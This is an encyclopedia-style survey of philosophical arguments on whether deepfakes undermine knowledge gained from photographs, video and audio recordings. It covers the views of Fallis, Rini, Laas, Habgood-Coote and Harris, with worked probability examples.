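# Arguments that deepfakes pose little threat to knowledge, and the objections to them

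## What deepfakes are and how recordings give knowledge

A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video made or altered with deep learning, the kind of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Philosophers have written about deepfakes since about 2018, mainly asking what happens to the knowledge people get from recordings (photographs, videos and sound recordings, whether accurate or manipulated) once convincing fakes exist. Pessimists expect grave damage to this knowledge, while optimists think the threat is small or manageable. Both labels concern only knowledge, so an optimist may still regard deepfake pornography as a serious wrong.

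In July 1969 a live broadcast let much of humanity learn, almost as it happened, that a man had walked on the Moon. A deepfake that appears to date from the same week shows President Richard Nixon delivering a speech about the loss of Apollo 11. Nixon's staff had prepared such a speech in case the mission ended in disaster, but he never had to give it. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, lists the video among the clips that commentators use to alarm their readers.

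Suppose someone who knows little about the period watches both videos, and both look to her like television from 1969. What does she have good reason to believe? And is her true belief about the landing still knowledge when a fake could have looked just as good?

### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fake sexual videos made by using deep learning to swap faces. A classic deepfake replaces one person's likeness with another's in existing footage, but people now also commonly train models to generate sound, images and video from scratch (*How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes*, Blog of the APA, 2025). "Synthetic media" is a broader term for all images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered.

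Cheap fakes, a term from Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, are misleading images or videos that can be made without AI. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, lists the usual methods: changing a video's speed, hiring a lookalike, or giving a false account of where and when the footage comes from. When Harris wrote, most visual misinformation consisted of cheap fakes. Some writers prefer "shallowfake" for much the same thing. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, count a doctored clip as a deepfake only if deep learning produced it.

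Writers disagree about whether a deepfake must be false or must aim to deceive. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) makes falsity part of the definition, saying that a deepfake creates "an apparent recording of an event that never took place". *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis 2020) says only that deepfakes "tend to" show people doing and saying things they did not do or say. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick 2026) defines them by technique, as synthetic media that put someone's likeness onto existing material or generate it there, and mentions neither falsity nor deception.

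Research on deepfakes focuses mostly on deception. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to analyse 826 papers and found a stated or implied definition of the term in 659. Deceptive uses appeared in 94.7% of those and non-deceptive uses in 16.7% (a paper could count towards both). The figures probably reflect what researchers work on as much as what they take the word to mean, since someone building a fraud detector has little reason to discuss harmless uses.

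One such use, described in Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, is a 2019 charity campaign in which the footballer David Beckham appeared to deliver a message about malaria in nine languages. Habgood-Coote objects that if deepfakes must aim to deceive, as the narrower usage requires, then the Nixon video is not one, and neither is a well-known clip of Barack Obama that appears in nearly every discussion of the subject. His own definition covers even a photograph from a camera that uses deep learning to focus. He admits that this is somewhat unintuitive, but replies that the narrower usage has similar problems.

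For questions about knowledge, the broad usage seems better. A viewer who cannot tell how a clip was made usually cannot tell why, and a clip that began as satire or art can mislead her as much as a malicious one once somebody reposts it without its label.

### Justification, testimony and defeaters

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, evidence and justified belief. A belief is justified when the believer has good grounds for it. Someone who reads the time from a working clock has a justified belief about the time, but someone who guesses does not, even if the guess is right. Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires at least a true belief, along with justification or something that serves the same purpose.

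Learning from testimony means learning something by being told it. If a neighbour tells a driver that the bridge is shut, the driver's belief is only as good as the neighbour's honesty and competence.

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens justification, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. For example, the viewer of the Nixon video might remember reading that all the astronauts came home. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, she might learn that the account that posted the video specialises in fakes. This removes her reason for thinking that Apollo 11 did not come back safely, but it does not show that it did.

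On the view Cavedon-Taylor sets out, we accept by default what others tell us and what we see in photographs, unless we have a positive reason for doubt (a "defeater"), such as knowing that the speaker lies or that the newspaper prints propaganda. Some philosophers disagree about testimony, and think we need positive grounds for trusting a speaker before we may believe them. Pessimists worry that the spread of deepfakes may itself be a defeater, one that applies to every video at once.

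### Why photographs seemed better evidence than drawings

Newspapers and courts use photographs as evidence in a way they do not use drawings. Hopkins reports the common explanation in *Factive Pictorial Experience* that a drawing informs us roughly as a reliable person's word does, while a photograph offers something more secure.

The difference is clearest with things that nobody meant to record. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a friend in a busy street and doesn't notice a stranger passing behind. The stranger is in the picture anyway, and a detective who examines it a year later can learn that he was there. If the photographer had drawn the scene instead, the stranger would appear only if she had noticed him or invented him. Drawings resemble testimony because what they show depends on the artist's beliefs about the scene.

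Kendall Walton gave the boldest account of this difference in 1984. He holds that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see through them to the things themselves. In old family photographs, he says, "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". On his view, cameras extend our sight, as mirrors and telescopes do, in this case to things remote in space and time. Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, identify the similarities between photographs and ordinary sight on which he relies. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different, just as your view of her would have. A faithful painter's portrait would also have changed, but only because the painter noticed the smile and chose to paint it. And when we confuse two things in a photograph, it tends to be because they look alike, as with ordinary sight.

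Cohen and Meskin reject the conclusion. In their view, seeing something requires a process that carries information about where the thing is in relation to the viewer. They take "information" to mean an objective link of probability, independent of what anyone believes. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its room because that temperature is much more probable given the reading than without it. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at 72°F. The image of the flower in a mirror changes as you move around, but the image of your grandmother in a photograph stays the same when you carry it across the room. The photograph carries information about how she looked but not about where she is, so looking at it is not seeing her. This lack also makes photographs so useful, because they work even when the viewer is not well placed to see the object.

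A faithful portrait in oils also carries information about looks, though, and people don't give it the same weight as a photograph. Cohen and Meskin explain this by what the viewer knows and believes. She recognises a photograph as a photograph and believes that photographs generally carry such information, whereas she cannot tell a faithful portrait from a flattering one. In a later exchange, *Photography and Its Epistemic Values* compares pictures with informants. Suppose you may ask one person one question about a dog. Some informants are obviously truthful, some are obvious charlatans, and with the rest you cannot tell. An honest informant in the last group has the information you want, but you have no reason to believe what they say.

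Deepfakes might matter here, although neither work discusses them. The genuine Apollo footage carries as much information about the landing as it ever did, in the sense that light from the scene fixed what the film shows. But for a viewer who cannot tell it from a fabrication, it has started to resemble a reliable source that can't be distinguished from unreliable ones. Cohen and Meskin explicitly hold that the special standing of photographs is contingent, and depends partly on how people have used them in the past and on what viewers believe about them.

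Cavedon-Taylor (2013) argues in *Photographically Based Knowledge* that photographs give perceptual knowledge, as looking does, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge. In his view, someone who learns from a drawing trusts the artist's skill and sincerity and shares responsibility for the belief with the artist, whereas someone who learns from a photograph need not trust the photographer. Richard Moran had made a related point about defeaters. A hearer loses her reason to believe what a speaker says if the speaker turns out not to be sincerely asserting anything. But a photograph of an afternoon in the park is just as good a record of it even if the photographer turns out not to be offering it as one.

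This independence has limits, as Habgood-Coote points out. A photographer can pose a scene. A group portrait that cuts off one guest can lead viewers to infer falsely that the guest was absent, and a picture of a smiling couple in wedding clothes does not show that they had a happy day. Viewers also constantly rely on captions, which are testimony. These limits are compatible with the perceptual view of what the picture itself depicts, but they mean that much of what people learn from photographs and video was never purely perceptual.

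The perceptual view matters more to the deepfake debate than either of its rivals. Pessimists such as the philosopher Regina Rini argue that deepfakes will take away recordings' independence from anybody's word, which assumes that recordings have had that independence until now.

### What "little threat" can mean

The optimists roughly agree that deepfakes pose little threat to knowledge, but they support this conclusion with different claims, so an objection that refutes one claim may not affect the others.

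Habgood-Coote argues that deepfakes don't change the kind of knowledge we get from video. He rejects the perceptual view because he thinks viewers never learned from the camera alone. They always relied on a social practice of taking, editing and publishing recordings, and on the people involved following its norms. Passing off a deepfake as genuine breaks those norms, but so did misleading edits, false captions and slowed-down clips. He concludes that deepfakes make an already imperfect practice worse without turning it into something else. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a shorter statement of the same case, he calls the fakes "bad news". The longer paper does not aim to show that deepfakes are not a problem, and it grants that there are important reasons for pessimism, which it finds in how people make and spread images.

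Someone could accept everything Habgood-Coote says about the kind of knowledge involved and still expect a ruinous loss of reliability. Hearing something from a neighbour is still testimony, even in a town where half the people lie. Fallis, a pessimist, takes a similar position, since the damage he predicts is a fall in the amount of information that videos carry. Habgood-Coote replies that a merely quantitative loss does not support talk of losing touch with a common reality, but surely that depends on how large the loss is.

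In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes reduce the information that videos and photographs carry, and that this does some epistemic harm. But they think the threat is not serious, because several mechanisms keep most images accurate, much like those that keep animal signals honest despite mimics. They acknowledge that these mechanisms don't guarantee the accuracy of any particular image, and that a single deepfake could do great damage if it swung an election or ruined a reputation. They also acknowledge that if honest and dishonest images became equally easy to produce, the mechanisms could fail and viewers might end up ignoring both. By their account, a convincing deepfake still took real skill and equipment in 2022, so this version of optimism is the one most vulnerable to changes in the technology.

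Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a video's power as evidence comes from its source as well as its content, so viewers who trust the right sources can substantially reduce whatever threat deepfakes pose. This can be true even if video no longer gives the same kind of knowledge. Harris allows in a note that, as deepfakes spread, video will arguably give less perceptual knowledge, though some video may still give knowledge that depends on trust in whoever shows it. Habgood-Coote points out that, from Rini's perspective, ranking videos by their sources effectively concedes her point, because the viewer is now relying on somebody's word. In the more recent essay, Harris has moved closer to Habgood-Coote and says that video footage "never spoke entirely for itself", since cheap fakes were always possible.

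That essay also admits that people do not always solve the problems they can solve. They withhold trust from good sources and give it to bad ones. Broadcasters that most viewers trusted carried the Apollo 11 footage, yet some viewers still decided that it was faked, perhaps with help from the film director Stanley Kubrick. Trusting the right sources also does not prevent another harm, which takes up much of the 2021 paper. Harris argues that deepfakes can create associations even in people who do not believe them, so a viewer who knows that a pornographic video is fake may still come to associate the woman in it with sex.

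## Three arguments that deepfakes threaten knowledge

Pessimists agree that convincing deepfakes damage knowledge, but they explain the damage differently. The philosopher Don Fallis thinks each video becomes weaker evidence for what it shows. Regina Rini thinks recordings will stop keeping people honest, which would also damage the knowledge we get from talking to each other. Oliver Laas thinks viewers lose the right to take a recording at face value. Fallis and Rini both published in August 2020, and Laas responded to them in 2023.

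### Fallis: videos carry less information

Like Cohen and Meskin, Fallis thinks of information in terms of probability. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, he takes his account of it from the philosopher Brian Skyrms and applies it to videos. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A video carries the information that an event happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. The bigger the difference, the more information it carries.
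2. The more information a video carries, the better it is as evidence.
3. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video will show an event that never happened.
4. Viewers cannot tell these videos from genuine ones.
5. So videos in general, including genuine ones, now carry less information and are weaker evidence.
6. People rely on videos to learn about things too far away or too long ago to see for themselves, so this is a serious threat to knowledge.

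*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* explains that Fallis compares the amounts of information in the first premise using a likelihood ratio, P(R|S) / P(R|not-S), where R is the video and S is the event. This is the probability of such a video if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event didn't happen. If the ratio is 1, the video is equally likely either way and provides no evidence about whether the event happened.

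Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe, and before seeing it you thought there was a 1% chance that she had. If such a video is 100 times as likely to appear when the bribe is real as when it isn't, you should now put the chance at about 50%. If fakes cut that ratio to 10, you should put it at only about 9%. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by the ratio gives 100 to 99 in the first case and 10 to 99 in the second.

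Suppose there are 20,000 rumours of this kind, of which 200 are true. Half of the true rumours produce a video, which makes 100 genuine videos, and one in 200 of the false rumours produces a misleading video, which makes 99. Someone who comes across one of these videos has about an even chance of watching a real bribe. If deepfakes then raise the number of misleading videos to one for every 20 false rumours, there will be 990 misleading videos alongside the same 100 genuine ones.

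The same fall in the ratio matters much less if the event was already plausible. If you had thought the bribe as likely as not, the video would leave you 91% confident instead of 99%. So by Fallis's measure, deepfakes do the most damage to videos of surprising events, the ones people most need. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* illustrates his argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. The video is 90% likely to be true before deepfakes and 50% likely afterward. Those percentages depend partly on how plausible the crime was, but whatever the starting point, a drop from 90% to 50% means that the ratio has fallen to a ninth of what it was.

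Fallis compares this to mimicry among snakes. Venomous coral snakes have bright bands, and some harmless king snakes have very similar ones. Where there are many king snakes, predators learn less about danger from the bands, even though the coral snakes are as venomous as ever. This holds only for predators that can't tell the two species apart. Similarly, how much information a video carries depends on who is watching, so a forensic analyst who can spot the fakes gets more information from a genuine video than an ordinary viewer does.

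Fallis distinguishes three harms in *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, a Northeastern Global News interview. Deepfakes cause false beliefs, stop people from acquiring true ones, and may leave even those with true beliefs without the justification they need for knowledge. All three appear in the bribery example. Someone who believes every such video will be wrong about 990 of them, while someone who believes none will miss 100 real bribes. Someone who believes just one, which happens to be genuine, is right, but her evidence made it only 9% likely that the bribe was real, so few people would say that she knows.

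Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, similarly sorts the harms of online fakes by whether they affect truth, belief or warrant (his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge). He adds that people may also miss out on true beliefs because they don't look into a question when sorting the real from the fake would take too long, even if they could do it.

The figures of 100 and 10 are only illustrations, and Fallis's measure alone doesn't show how large the real loss is. Cheap tools for making false videos have very probably lowered the ratio, but they can't have lowered it equally for every video, because somebody has to want the fake. A mayor's opponents might go to some trouble to forge a video of a bribe, whereas hardly anyone would forge a video of a bus arriving late. The time and money needed to make a fake also matter. As Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) points out,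 people trust recordings partly because faking them has taken so much of both.

The optimists object to different steps. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* rejects only the last step. Harris's argument about trusted sources challenges the premise that viewers can't tell fakes from genuine videos, since the ratio may be much higher for a careful broadcaster than for an anonymous account. Fallis would partly agree, since in the interview he advises people to ask who the source is and whether the content is plausible.

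### Rini: recordings stop keeping people honest

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, says that Fallis's argument concerns knowledge from visual perception and Rini's concerns knowledge from testimony. The distinction is helpful because Rini worries less about what people will conclude from watching videos than about how deepfakes will affect what they tell each other.

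Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts by asking why it is reasonable to believe what people say. Part of her answer is that listeners expect speakers to be sincere and to know what they are talking about, and speakers who keep falling short get a reputation as liars or idiots. Recordings make it more likely that they will pay this price. Rini calls this role the "epistemic backstop", and her argument is that deepfakes will remove it:

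1. It is reasonable to believe what people say partly because they have an incentive to be honest and careful.
2. Recordings strengthen this incentive, both by exposing false statements and by making people wary of making them.
3. Recordings can do this because they provide perceptual evidence, which doesn't depend on anybody's word and usually outweighs testimony.
4. Public disputes over deepfakes will turn recordings into something like testimony, only as reliable as the people who produce them.
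5. So recordings will no longer be able to expose false statements or deter people from making them.
6. So it will become less reasonable to believe what people say.

Rini calls the exposure of false statements "acute correction", and her main example is a genuine recording of President Nixon. In 1974 he denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides publicly vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In a more recent case, Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied in 2018 that he had sexually harassed a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it through his own body. The public didn't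 accept this, and he had to resign.

Recordings can also help when witnesses are honest but confused. People who saw the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963 disagreed about where the shots had come from, and investigators could check their accounts against a film by a bystander, Abraham Zapruder. The film may also have misled the investigators. Rini cites the journalist Max Holland, who thinks the first shot came before Zapruder turned on his camera, and that the official inquiry went wrong by trying to fit all three shots into the film.

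Rini thinks the deterrent effect of recordings, which she calls "passive regulation", matters more than the corrections. In 2017 President Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, and hinted on Twitter that there might be tapes of their conversations. A month later he said he had made no recordings. According to Rini, many observers took the possibility of tapes as a reason to believe Comey, who knew what had happened to Nixon and presumably chose his words accordingly. So the possibility of a recording can make testimony more credible even when no recording exists.

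She suspects that people give false testimony much less often than they did before recording devices became widespread, though this would be very difficult to test. She limits the claim to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home.

The perceptual premise relies on the view, which Rini takes from Cavedon-Taylor, that looking at a photograph is more like seeing than like being told. She illustrates it with Leo von Klenze's painting of a Greek temple in Sicily. She had visited the temple, and when she saw the painting in Berlin, something seemed wrong. A photograph confirmed that the temple and the city don't look the way Klenze painted them from any location. She trusted the photograph over the painting because Klenze's taste had shaped the painting, and taste has much less room to shape a photograph.

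Rini thinks the main danger of deepfakes is that people will come to doubt recordings in general, not that they will believe fake ones. She imagines that, late in an election campaign, someone releases an audio recording in which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents, and Trump says that it is a deepfake. Rini, who is no admirer of Trump, says she would seriously doubt the recording, because many people would have a motive to fake it. She calls such an episode a "backstop crisis". Whether or not the recording is genuine, the public learns that "there is no longer any such thing as a 'smoking gun' tape". After a few such crises, people start to wonder about every recording. Speakers then realise that they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

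There is an obvious objection, which Rini raises herself. People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and Photoshop has made it easy, yet testimony still seems to work. She gives four reasons why deepfakes might be worse:

- Video and audio are more gripping than still pictures and feel more like reality, so losing confidence in them may be a greater shock.
- Forgers will be able to answer challenges quickly, with new recordings made to fit.
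- Machine learning lets people mass-produce false videos, as they already do with false news stories, until the public gives up on telling what is true.
- Video has acted as a backstop for photographs, so photographs could lose credibility without much harm.

The point about quick answers to challenges comes from a 2016 case in which a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. This was convincing because nobody could have faked two matching videos so quickly. Fallis's measure gives the same result, since the ratios for two independent videos multiply, so two videos with a ratio of 10 are together as good as one with a ratio of 100. But if one forger can easily make both, they are no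 longer independent, and the second adds very little.

The claim that video has protected photographs is probably the most important of the four. Rini's example is a 2019 photograph in which Joe Biden seems to be nibbling his wife's finger at a campaign rally. A journalist who suspected a fake looked for a video of the event, which showed something only slightly less strange. If this is typical, photographs may already carry no more weight as evidence than testimony, and people may be relying on video to check them. That would explain why Photoshop didn't lead to disaster. But it would also mean that people coped with the decline of photographs by turning to video, so it matters a lot whether they have anything to turn to after video.

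Some people might welcome the change because they think nobody should have trusted recordings so much. Rini disagrees, but argues that even they should worry about the transition. The oldest surviving film dates from 1888, and nobody alive in the developed world remembers a time before people relied on recordings. Societies had ways of judging testimony in the early nineteenth century, but people today have no training in them, and Rini doubts that those methods would suit instant global communication. In a note, she adds that the loss would be unequal, because smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans to confront a public that didn't believe them, and nineteenth-century habits of judging testimony served marginalised people badly.

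Rini admits that her claims about the consequences of backstop crises are "speculative and somewhat vague". She was thinking five or ten years ahead, to roughly 2025 to 2030, so one can now start to look for the effects.

Habgood-Coote, who rejects the perceptual view, would deny the third premise. If he is right, recordings never had the independence that deepfakes are supposed to take away. One could also accept that recordings will become like testimony but deny that this will make them useless as a check. People catch liars with other witnesses, documents and physical traces, so it isn't clear that recordings were ever the only check. Harris similarly argues that we often have independent ways to find out whether a video matches reality.

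### Laas: viewers lose a default entitlement

Laas is interested in what a viewer may believe before she has checked anything. Suppose a friend forwards a video of a flooded street in the town where your sister lives. Most people would just believe that the street had flooded, and Laas starts from the view that they are entitled to, unless they have a defeater. His argument is that deepfakes take away this entitlement:

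1. By default, we are entitled to believe what a recording shows.
2. This entitlement depends on trust in recording technology.
3. Deepfakes undermine that trust.
4. So we are no longer entitled to believe what a recording shows by default.
5. A recording is now more like a handmade image. How credible it is depends partly on how credible its source is, as with testimony.

You might still end up as confident about the flood as before, perhaps because you ask your friend and learn that the video came from your sister's neighbour. But you are no longer entitled to believe the video without checking its source. This matters little for one video, though people watch many videos and can't check where most of them came from.

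One objection to the premise about trust is that cameras work as well as they ever did, so deepfakes give us no reason to distrust them. But a viewer almost always has only a file that looks as though it came from a camera, and deepfakes are a reason to doubt that it did. Laas also suggests that trusting a technology involves more than predicting that it will work. When it fails, people can feel let down in a way that a mistaken prediction doesn't explain.

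Even if recordings have become like testimony, we may still be entitled to believe them by default, until we have a reason not to. Cavedon-Taylor, whose view of photographs Laas extends to other recordings, thinks that we accept testimony by default too, although the conditions for believing it are stricter. Laas avoids this objection by considering only cases in which a hearer has reasons to trust the speaker. Philosophers who think that all testimony needs such reasons will find his conclusion easier to accept.

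Cavedon-Taylor's own prediction about digital manipulation was in one way bleaker. Rini reports in a note that he thought that if awareness of manipulation thoroughly eroded trust in photographs, a rational viewer would need positive reasons to think a photograph had been reliably made. She wouldn't even be taking the photographer's word for it, because her belief would be an inference from those reasons, the way a doctor infers an illness from a test whose accuracy she knows.

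The main optimistic objection to Laas is that losing trust in recordings may not mean losing the entitlement to believe them. If most recordings are still genuine, perhaps a viewer who hears that fakes exist has no good reason to doubt the one in front of her, and any distrust she feels may be a mistake. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* sides with the pessimists, claiming that any loss of trust weakens the justification that videos give.

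### Where the three arguments come apart

Fallis describes a loss that is a matter of degree, Rini describes a change in kind, and Laas describes a loss of entitlement. These might happen together, but they don't have to.

If forgers filled a country's internet with convincing fakes and nobody noticed, people would believe many false things. Fallis's ratio would fall sharply, because it depends on how often misleading videos occur and whether viewers can tell them apart, not on viewers' opinions. But Rini's backstop would still work, because politicians would still fear being secretly recorded. The loss of trust that Laas describes wouldn't have begun either, because nobody would distrust recordings, though one might wonder whether trust in such unreliable recordings could entitle anyone to beliefs based on them.

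In a country with hardly any fakes, everyone might still be convinced that fakes are everywhere. The ratio would be as high as ever, and a viewer who believed what she saw would nearly always be right. But a politician could dismiss a genuine recording, and people would no longer accept what they see by default. Rini and Laas can explain what has gone wrong much more easily than Fallis can. He could say that people are missing true beliefs, but the cause would be a false opinion about videos, and the videos would carry as much information as before.

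Laas thinks that his account is more fundamental than the other two because it explains the observations that motivated them. Fallis objected that Rini doesn't explain how deepfakes undermine the norms that go with recordings, and Laas answers that they do so by destroying trust. He also says that Fallis's information argument doesn't apply to the present because misleading videos are not yet common.

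This last point seems too quick, because the ratio can fall a long way while fakes remain rare. Suppose that half of true rumours produce videos, and that the share of false rumours that produce a misleading video rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Fakes are still rare, but the ratio falls from 5,000 to 500. For a rumour with a 1% chance of being true, the confidence a viewer should have after seeing a video falls from about 98% to about 83%, which is a real loss but not a catastrophic one. For a rumour with a one in 10,000 chance, it falls from about 33% to about 5%. So whether Fallis's argument already applies depends a good deal on which videos one has in mind.

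The arguments also call for different remedies. Suppose a company built a reliable service for marking genuine videos. This would immediately help with Fallis's problem, because a marked video would have a high ratio. It might also solve Laas's problem if people came to trust the service, which is why he considers such technical systems. Rini would have to ask whether viewers were now taking the company's word for what happened. If so, recordings would be more reliable than before but still a form of testimony, and a politician caught on tape could accuse the company of lying.

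## The argument from trusted sources

In the bribery example, the viewer had only the video to go on. In practice people usually know something about where a video came from, and Harris argues in *Video on demand* that trust in the right sources can therefore contain most of the threat. A clip of the mayor taking a bribe is weak evidence if it was posted by an account that opened yesterday, however real it looks, but strong evidence if a careful broadcaster shows it. Harris doesn't expect deepfakes to change this.

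He also points out that the spread of deepfakes limits what a forger can do with them, because once everyone can produce video evidence on demand, a video from an unknown source proves very little.

Part of this argument is Harris's psychological claim that an audience may find a realistic video unconvincing if it comes from a dubious source, and a weak one compelling if it comes from a source they trust. This doesn't show that people react well, since those who trust a liar will also find his weak videos compelling. Harris says the trust must be appropriate, so his argument depends heavily on whether viewers can work out whom to trust.

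Context also includes how a recording was made. In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell discusses an audio recording that Ambra Battilana Gutierrez secretly made of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, in which he appears to admit to touching her breast the day before. The sound is poor, but listeners expect that from a hidden microphone, and a man who doesn't know he is being recorded is probably speaking candidly. A polished recording might have seemed staged. This supports Harris, because the content alone doesn't explain why the recording was so convincing. But the acceptance of poor sound also helps forgers. Sorell says a deepfake in the same style wouldn't need better sound to convince people. A forger can easily imitate muffled sound, but would find it much harder to get a named woman to stand by the recording and *The New Yorker* to publish it.

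### The man in the locked room

In his later essay, Harris compares deepfakes to a sceptical puzzle from a 1984 book by the philosopher Barry Stroud. Stroud imagined a man who wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. The puzzle is whether he can know that the events on the screens are really happening outside. He can check whether the screens agree with each other, but they could all agree and still be wrong. Even if every screen shows a live feed, he cannot find that out.

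Stroud's room illustrates a problem that René Descartes raised in the 17th century. If we know the world only through representations in our own minds, a dream or a deceiving demon could give us the same experiences, and we couldn't tell. Descartes replied that he could prove that a perfect God exists, who would not allow systematic deception. Most philosophers think his reply is circular, and Harris doesn't defend it, but he thinks a similar strategy works for videos. Nothing in a video guarantees that it is accurate, because a forger could have made one just like it. Comparing it with other videos may not help, since AI could generate a set that agree. The guarantee has to come from outside the videos, and Harris thinks trusted sources can provide it.

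The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar appeal in *Reality+* (2022), a book about virtual worlds. He thinks that when fakes become too good for anyone to spot, people will have to rely on sources they have reason to trust to authenticate footage.

Ordinary viewers are better off than the man locked in the room, who has only the screens, because they can check some of what they see in other ways. Someone who sees on the local news that a street has flooded can go and look, though she can't do this for most of what she watches. She can also ask people whose honesty she has had years to judge.

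Since the guarantee comes from outside the video, the argument doesn't depend on fakes having visible flaws. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider the extreme case of fakes that cost nothing to make and are indistinguishable from genuine recordings. They criticize earlier legal proposals for assuming that a fake will always contain some hidden sign. They think people can handle even perfect fakes as they have always handled spoken testimony, which anyone can falsify for free, by looking at the circumstances. Their model is the courtroom, where lawyers can challenge each piece of evidence. But someone scrolling through videos on her phone can't cross-examine anybody, so she depends much more on someone else having questioned the evidence.

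### What an endorsement is worth

In the bribery example, deepfakes cut the likelihood ratio to 10, and the viewer should have been only about 9% confident because there were 990 fake videos alongside the 100 genuine ones. Now suppose that a news outlet receives all of these videos and passes on half of the genuine ones and 1% of the fakes. It is 50 times as likely to pass on a genuine video as a fake one, so its endorsement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 50 and raises the odds from 10:99 to 500:99. The outlet will have shown 50 genuine videos and about 10 fakes, so a viewer who sees the video there should be about 83% confident.

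This is far better than 9%, but an outlet that got one bribery story in six wrong would soon lose its reputation. If it let through only one fake in 1,000, the viewer could be 98% confident. If it passed on 80% of the genuine videos and 20% of the fakes, she should be only 29% confident. If it showed every video that might embarrass the mayor, its endorsement would add nothing, and her confidence would stay at 9%.

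If the fakes are good enough, looking harder at the videos won't make the outlet 50 times as likely to pass on a genuine video as a fake one. Its reporters have to find out things that the videos don't show, such as who did the filming and where the mayor was that evening. So relying on trusted sources doesn't remove the problem that deepfakes create, but it passes the problem to people who have more time and better means of solving it.

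Endorsement doesn't reverse the loss that Fallis describes, either. Before deepfakes, when the ratio was 100, the same outlet's endorsement would have raised it to 5,000. Now the endorsement raises it only to 500, which is the same tenfold fall as without the endorsement. The viewer's confidence falls less, from 98% to 83%, because 5,000 was more than she needed.

### Whether Harris has conceded Rini's point

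Habgood-Coote remarks that ranking sources means conceding Rini's point about recordings turning into testimony. Harris can answer that cheap fakes always made viewers depend on context. But Carlson (2021), in *Skepticism and the Digital Information Environment*, argues that even a heavily altered film photograph starts with light from something in front of the camera, whereas a deepfake need not. Viewers of a cheap fake that shows a real riot but names the wrong city can still learn that a riot happened somewhere. They can't learn even that from AI-generated footage. Harris could reply that people rarely want to know merely that something happened somewhere. Someone watching the bribery video wants to know about the mayor, and a lookalike can fool that viewer as well as a deepfake can.

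This reply seems right that recordings could already be faked, but Rini doesn't need to deny that. Junichi Fukuda's accuser had a recording as well as her own account, and the recording added support because faking his voice would have been much harder than lying about him. If faking becomes as easy as lying, a recording she made herself will add almost nothing to her word. Ranking sources can't restore that support, because listeners already considered their opinion of her when judging her account. On this point, Harris's argument leaves Rini's largely intact.

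Habgood-Coote suggests that the concession may not matter much if people have always kept testimony honest by checking different accounts against each other. This is plausible for a public event with many witnesses, but less so for a private conversation between two people, where one denies the other's account and there is nobody else to ask.

Trusting sources also means giving up a kind of independence, even when the sources are reliable. Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, argues that people value seeing things for themselves. Someone who wants to know about the weather could ask a partner who has just come in, but most people would probably rather look out of the window. Phones and social media let people see many more things that they once had to take on someone's word. A viewer who relies on a broadcaster's endorsement may learn just as much as she would by looking, but she depends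 on the broadcaster for that knowledge.

### How viewers know their sources

Most people know the reporters they trust only from screens, and a forger who can imitate a mayor can also imitate a newsreader and a studio. Harris (2022) describes reliable sources online as surrounded by counterfeits, with fake news obscuring authentic news, and trolls and bots obscuring real people.

The argument from trusted sources seems to face what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. To sort good videos from bad ones, you need a reliable method, but to find out whether a method is reliable, you seem to need to have sorted some videos already. Harris raises a version of this problem for technical ways of checking media in *Synthetic Media Detection, the Wheel, and the Burden of Proof*. In the case of trusted sources, a viewer who trusts a broadcaster because its videos have been accurate, and thinks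 the videos have been accurate because she trusts the broadcaster, is reasoning in a circle.

She can break the circle by starting with reports that she can check without recordings, such as a broadcaster's account of a match she attended or a flooded street she walked down. Over some years, these checks give her a track record to go on. But the stories she can check are mostly local and dull, so hardly anyone would fake them, and an outlet that is reliable about road closures may do much worse with footage from a war. She also never sees the fakes that the outlet rejects, so she can't tell that it lets through only 1% of them. She can only notice when something it showed turns out to be false, and she will usually learn this from another outlet, which she has checked no more thoroughly. The track record is still much better than nothing, especially if the outlets are rivals with a reason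 to expose each other's mistakes.

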